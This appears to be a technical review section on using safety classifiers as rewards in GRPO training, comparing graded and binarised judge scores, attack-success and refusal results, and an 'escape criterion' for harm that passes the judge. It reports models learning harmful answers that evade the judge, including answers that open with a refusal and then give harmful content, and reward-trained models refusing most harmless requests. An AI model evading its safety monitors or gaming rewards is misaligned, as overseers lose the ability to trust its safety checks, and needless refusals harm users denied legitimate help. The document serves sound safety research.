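Errors that help on average may also be bad for safety. Suppose the mediocre answer is a clumsy refusal and the three bad answers are harmful. Underrating the refusal gets the policy to the ideal refusal sooner, but harmful answers become slightly more common at first. With correct scores, harmful answers become rarer from the start, but the policy stalls at the clumsy but safe refusal. A developer with a short training run might well prefer the correct scores.

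Adversarial prompts can turn a benign error into a serious one. On a plain request for bomb-making instructions, a policy might comply once in 10,000 attempts, so a reward model that overrates the instructions would have almost no effect on training. A jailbreak could raise that rate to one in two, and the same error would then push the policy towards complying about 5,000 times as strongly, if the advantage stays the same. A policy trained on the jailbreak will quickly learn to comply. If developers leave the jailbreak out of training, the error has no effect there, but whether the policy resists the jailbreak then depends on how well its refusals generalise, which a theory about a single prompt can't predict.

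Harm-aware accuracy could therefore be too optimistic if developers calculate it only on ordinary harmful prompts. A policy that nearly always refuses these prompts gets a high average score, so the measure excludes many cases in which a harmful answer outscores the preferred refusal. On a jailbreak, the policy's answers may be mostly harmful. If they score lower than its usual refusals, the average falls, and the measure would count some of the errors it excluded on ordinary prompts.

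## Safety judges as rewards: the same ranking on different scales

A developer who wants a safer policy can use an existing safety judge instead of training a reward model. The judge estimates the probability that an answer is harmful, and that estimate can serve as the reward. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained policies this way with GRPO and then measured attack success. In one version, they reduced the judge's probability to a safe or unsafe verdict, which changes the distances between scores but never reverses their order.

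The judge, Jev, is a commercial model that returns the probability of a given label without writing any text, which makes it fast and cheap. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that it came within three percentage points of GPT-6 on questions that can be settled from the text alone, at 0.36% of the price. It fell behind on maths, code and logic, where the judge has to work out the verdict.

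For an answer to a harmful prompt, Jev estimates p, the probability that the answer meaningfully helps someone cause harm, and the reward is 1 − p. For all other prompts, the reward is 1 minus the probability that the answer is a refusal, which discourages the policy from refusing everything.

### Validating the judge

Lee and colleagues define Jev's confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p. They set the threshold for a confident verdict at 0.93, the lowest value at which such verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled answers. An answer with a p of 0.05 is therefore confidently judged safe, while one with a p of 0.20 counts as uncertain. A developer can send uncertain answers to a stronger judge, but confident verdicts get no second check, so the dangerous error is giving a harmful answer a p below 0.07.

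Jev made this error on 30 of 267 harmful answers in a human-labelled test set, and it never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, missed about as many when the researchers treated the same share of answers as uncertain. Each also missed about half of Jev's 30. Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about three of those 30 if its errors were independent of Jev's, so a second judge adds less protection than it would with independent errors.

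On the same test set, a random harmful answer got a higher p than a random harmless one about 95% of the time. This figure, the AUC, is similar to pairwise accuracy but also compares answers to different prompts. So a judge can rank answers very well and still confidently pass 11% of the harmful ones.

### The escape criterion

The researchers tested whether a policy learns to write the kind of harmful answer that Jev misses. They had another judge, Qwen3Guard, label the answers the policy wrote during training, then calculated the passed-harm rate, which is the share of answers to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard labels unsafe and Jev confidently passes.

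The escape criterion compares this rate in steps 150–299 with the rate in the first 50 steps. If the 95% interval for the change is entirely above zero, harm has escaped the judge, and the developer should change the judge or the reward. If the interval is entirely below zero, the reward passes. If it includes zero, people have to check a sample of answers.

The criterion uses the amount of missed harm rather than the share of harmful answers missed, because the share can rise while the amount falls. In one Llama run, the share of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed rose from 14% early in training to 18% later, which could be mistaken for escape. Over the same period, harmful answers fell from 10.3% to 3.0% of all answers to harmful prompts, so the passed-harm rate, measured over all those answers, fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. The share rose because training removed the harm that Jev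 catches faster than the harm it misses.

One reason for caution about the criterion is that Lee and colleagues fixed only the rule for the confidence threshold in advance and based the other rules on the study's results. Another is that Qwen3Guard seems to overstate the harm. Of 18 late answers that it called unsafe and Jev confidently passed, the final human labels marked only two as harmful, although the two annotators often disagreed. Two stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one of the ten confidently passed answers that the human labels marked as harmful.

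### Attack success on Llama and Qwen

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 300 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 prompts per step. About 40% of the prompts were harmful, 30% were borderline and 30% were ordinary instructions. Besides Jev's probability, they tried these rewards:

- Jev's probability cut at 0.5, so that an answer to a harmful prompt gets 1 or 0
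- yes-or-no verdicts on harmful prompts from GPT-4o-mini
- Jev's probability, with GPT-4o-mini deciding the uncertain cases
- WildGuard's probability instead of Jev's
- Jev's probability, with a helpfulness score added on the other prompts

The table gives the final results of two training runs for each reward, in percent. Attack success is measured on 300 HarmBench requests, with one attempt each and apparently no added jailbreaks. Refusals are measured on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. For the win rate, gpt-oss-120b compared the trained policy's answers to 805 ordinary AlpacaEval instructions with the starting policy's answers.

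| Policy and reward | Attack success | Needless refusals | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama before training** | 28.7 | 28.7 | 50 |
| Jev's probability | 4.0 and 15.3 | 25.6 and 15.7 | 22.7 and 34.1 |
| Jev, cut to safe or unsafe | 16.3 and 16.7 | 9.0 and 24.0 | 27.5 and 33.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini's verdicts | 6.0 and 7.7 | 29.7 and 31.5 | 25.3 and 33.1 |
| Jev, GPT-4o-mini if uncertain | 2.3 and 9.7 | 49.7 and 39.3 | 17.0 and 26.2 |
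| WildGuard's probability | 4.0 and 6.3 | 59.1 and 19.6 | 40.3 and 45.2 |
| Jev's probability and helpfulness | 1.7 and 3.3 | 42.8 and 22.9 | 59.4 and 53.2 |
| **Qwen before training** | 24.0 | 17.9 | 50 |
| Jev's probability | 5.3 and 4.7 | 47.8 and 76.9 | 16.8 and 19.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini's verdicts | 17.0 and 19.7 | 19.2 and 15.5 | 17.8 and 25.6 |
| Jev, GPT-4o-mini if uncertain | 6.0 and 23.7 | 74.3 and 17.7 | 13.3 and 20.0 |
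| Jev's probability and helpfulness | 2.7 and 11.7 | 70.2 and 26.6 | 44.1 and 46.5 |

Using Jev's probability as the reward lowered attack success on both policies, but Qwen then refused far more harmless requests than before, while Llama refused fewer. The study covers only single-turn chat, so it doesn't show whether these policies would resist a user who works towards a harmful request over several messages.

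Reducing the same judge's probability to a safe or unsafe label weakened the effect. The final figures show a clear difference in only one of the two runs, but they depend a lot on when training stopped. In Llama's second run with the full probability, attack success was 1.3% at step 200 before rising to 15.3%. In both runs, attack success was higher with the label than with the full probability at steps 100, 200 and 300. Averaged over those steps, it was 23% and 14% with the label, against 8% and 7% with the full probability.

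The cut reward also met the escape criterion in both runs, with the passed-harm rate rising from 2.4% to 3.9% and from 2.0% to 3.7%. The rate fell in all eleven runs that used Jev's probability on harmful prompts, and the fall was significant in seven. Some of those eleven runs used other training settings. The human audit didn't include any answers from the runs with the cut, and the researchers never tried the cut on Qwen.

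A binary reward isn't always worse than a graded one. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts are binary, as is Jev's thresholded probability, but on Llama they led to lower final attack success, although one of the GPT-4o-mini runs had reached 73% at step 100. Using a probability as the reward doesn't guarantee a good result either. With WildGuard's probability, many answers late in training opened with a refusal but then supplied the harmful content. Qwen3Guard, one of the study's two reference judges, missed most of these, so the problem was visible only with the other, gpt-oss-120b.

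### The cost of rewarding only safety

With Jev's probability alone as the reward, Llama's answers to ordinary instructions beat those of the starting policy only 23% and 34% of the time. Refusals are unlikely to be the main reason, since Llama refused less often than before. Its average answer length fell from 444 tokens to 183 and 283. On ordinary prompts the reward depends only on whether the answer refuses, so a one-line reply scores as well as a thorough one.

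To fix this, Lee and colleagues had Jev rate helpfulness from 0 to 4 on all prompts except the harmful ones. The reward for the rated prompts became the rating divided by four, minus the probability of a refusal. Llama's win rate rose to 59% and 53%, above the starting policy, and Qwen's recovered to 44% and 47%. Llama's answers were still shorter than the original ones, so length can't explain its wins. Attack success stayed as low or fell further in three of the four runs, but needless refusals remained common on both policies.

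Adding helpfulness didn't change how the reward scores answers to harmful prompts, so the rewards with and without it would get the same mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on any set of harmful prompts. Yet one produced a Llama policy that was safer and much more helpful than the other did.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a more extreme case. The reward was 1 if the Qwen3Guard classifier considered both the policy's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise, and all the training prompts were harmful. With written reasoning turned off, training raised Qwen3-4B's share of safe answers from 65% to 100% and its refusal rate from 13% to 97%. Harmful prompts made up 90% of the test set, so most of these refusals may have been right. But if the refusal rate covers the whole set, the policy must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts too. With a reward that also scored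 helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate was 5%, and 98% of answers were safe according to one judge and 87% according to another.

Rewarding only safety doesn't always make a policy less helpful. In *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), training only on a safety classifier's feedback made all the policies more helpful on jailbreak prompts, and all but the smallest more helpful on benign prompts. The policies became less helpful on plainly harmful prompts, which may be what a developer wants.

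### Three answers in the same order

Lee and colleagues didn't set out to test reciprocal rank. Their only ranking test on answers to the same prompt was for helpfulness, where Jev scored the preferred answer higher in 77% of 300 pairs, equivalent to an MRR of 0.885. But their comparison of the full and cut rewards involves the distance between scores and ties, both of which rank statistics handle badly.

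In GRPO, the distance between scores affects each answer's advantage:

advantage = (score − average) / standard deviation

Suppose a policy writes a good refusal, an unsafe answer and an even worse one, and the judge gives them rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training reinforces the refusal, discourages the worst answer, and has no direct effect on the other unsafe answer.

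If the judge instead scores that middle answer 0.89, the order is the same, so reciprocal rank, first-place accuracy and pairwise accuracy are all still 1. But the advantages become 0.72, 0.69 and −1.41, so training reinforces the unsafe middle answer 96% as strongly as the refusal.

The next table adds the results when the developer makes these rewards binary with a threshold of 0.5, counting a reward of exactly 0.5 as unsafe. When answers tie, the reciprocal rank is the average over the tied positions.

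| Judge's rewards | Cut? | Advantages | Reciprocal rank of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | No | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | Yes | 1.41, −0.71, −0.71 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.89, 0.1 | No | 0.72, 0.69, −1.41 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.89, 0.1 | Yes | 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 | 0.75 |

The cut barely changes the advantages when the middle answer scores 0.89, but it lowers the reciprocal rank to 0.75. If the middle answer scores 0.5 instead, the cut changes the advantages a lot and leaves the reciprocal rank the same. Raising that score to 0.51, just above the threshold, would change the middle answer's advantage under the cut from −0.71 to 0.71, while its advantage under the full probability would be only 0.02.

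The effect of a ranking error also depends on the distance between the swapped rewards, although *GRRM* (2026) argues that any swap in the order of a group misleads GRPO. If the judge swaps rewards of 0.9 and 0.89, the refusal's advantage drops by only 0.03, whereas swapping 0.9 and 0.5 lowers it from 1.22 to 0. Both swaps cut the reciprocal rank from 1 to 0.5.

One alternative is to train on ranks alone. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) replaces GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced values from 2 for the highest score to −2 for the lowest, so the three answers would get 2, 0 and −2 in both cases. The paper reports better results than with GRPO on tasks such as summarisation and chat, but its comparison wasn't about safety. A ranking test matches this kind of training more closely, although with eight answers the second-placed one still gets 1.43, well over half of what the first gets.

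### Where the cut loses information

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so it is sensitive to the relative distances between them but not to their overall size. *TreeRPO* (2025) points out that rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 give the same advantages as rewards of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51. Overall size does matter for methods that don't divide by the standard deviation, such as RLOO. In an experiment with RLOO, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* squeezed the gold reward model's scores together without changing their order. The reward model's accuracy was still 100%, but quality rose much more slowly than with reward models that ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly.

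Lee and colleagues explain their result by saying that binary rewards give the policy signals that are rare but too large. The signals were rare. On Llama, all eight rewards were identical for 92% of harmful prompts with the cut, compared with 70% to 75% with the full probability, and a group of identical rewards gives the policy no training signal. With about 13 harmful prompts per step, roughly one gave a signal with the cut and three or four did without it. The claim about size is less convincing. Early in training, the standard deviation of rewards within groups that gave a signal was 0.41 with the cut and 0.06 without it, but GRPO divides by that standard deviation, which removes most of the difference.

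A better explanation may be that the full probability still penalises harmful answers that Jev passes. Suppose Jev gives seven refusals a 0.99 probability of being safe and one subtly harmful answer 0.95. With the cut, all eight get a reward of 1, so the policy learns nothing from them. With the full probability, the harmful answer's advantage is −2.65 and each refusal's is 0.38. According to a formula in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026), a pass/fail reward would give the same advantages if the harmful answer had failed. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

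The same magnification can hurt training when small reward differences are noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that dividing by each group's standard deviation changes little when rewards are 0 or 1, but can greatly amplify a tiny difference between fractional rewards. If Jev gives a bare refusal 0.99 and an equally safe but more helpful answer 0.98, GRPO could push the policy towards bare refusals.

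Some ties are therefore useful. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) merged scores that were too close to tell apart before using them in GRPO. For one reward model, GRM, every correct answer outscored every wrong one on 83% of test prompts before merging and 35% after. Yet with a weak KL penalty, the policy trained on merged scores solved 46% of a set of maths problems, while the policy trained on the original scores solved 40%. The policy had solved 47% before training, so merging mainly prevented training from making it worse. A tie between two equally good refusals removes noise, but a tie between a refusal and a harmful answer removes information needed for safety training. With ties averaged, MRR falls in both cases if only one of the refusals counts as preferred.

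Developers can also use a reward with a few grades, instead of a full probability or only two values. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, recommends at least three grades, such as 0, 0.5 and 1, because a pass/fail record can stay the same while the underlying scores drift towards the threshold. Lee and colleagues tested no intermediate grades. Larger groups of answers help with the shortage of useful training signals. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), 69% of the logged groups in one run gave the policy no training signal when each had four answers, and results improved greatly with eight.

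Rank statistics still carry some information about how a judge performs under GRPO. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school maths against language models that judged whether an answer was correct. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, policies tended to end up fooling a judge less when its AUC was higher (rank correlation −0.69). Twelve combinations were too few to separate the effect of AUC from the effect of the ability gap between policy and judge, and the errors that got past the judges were wrong maths answers rather than harmful advice.
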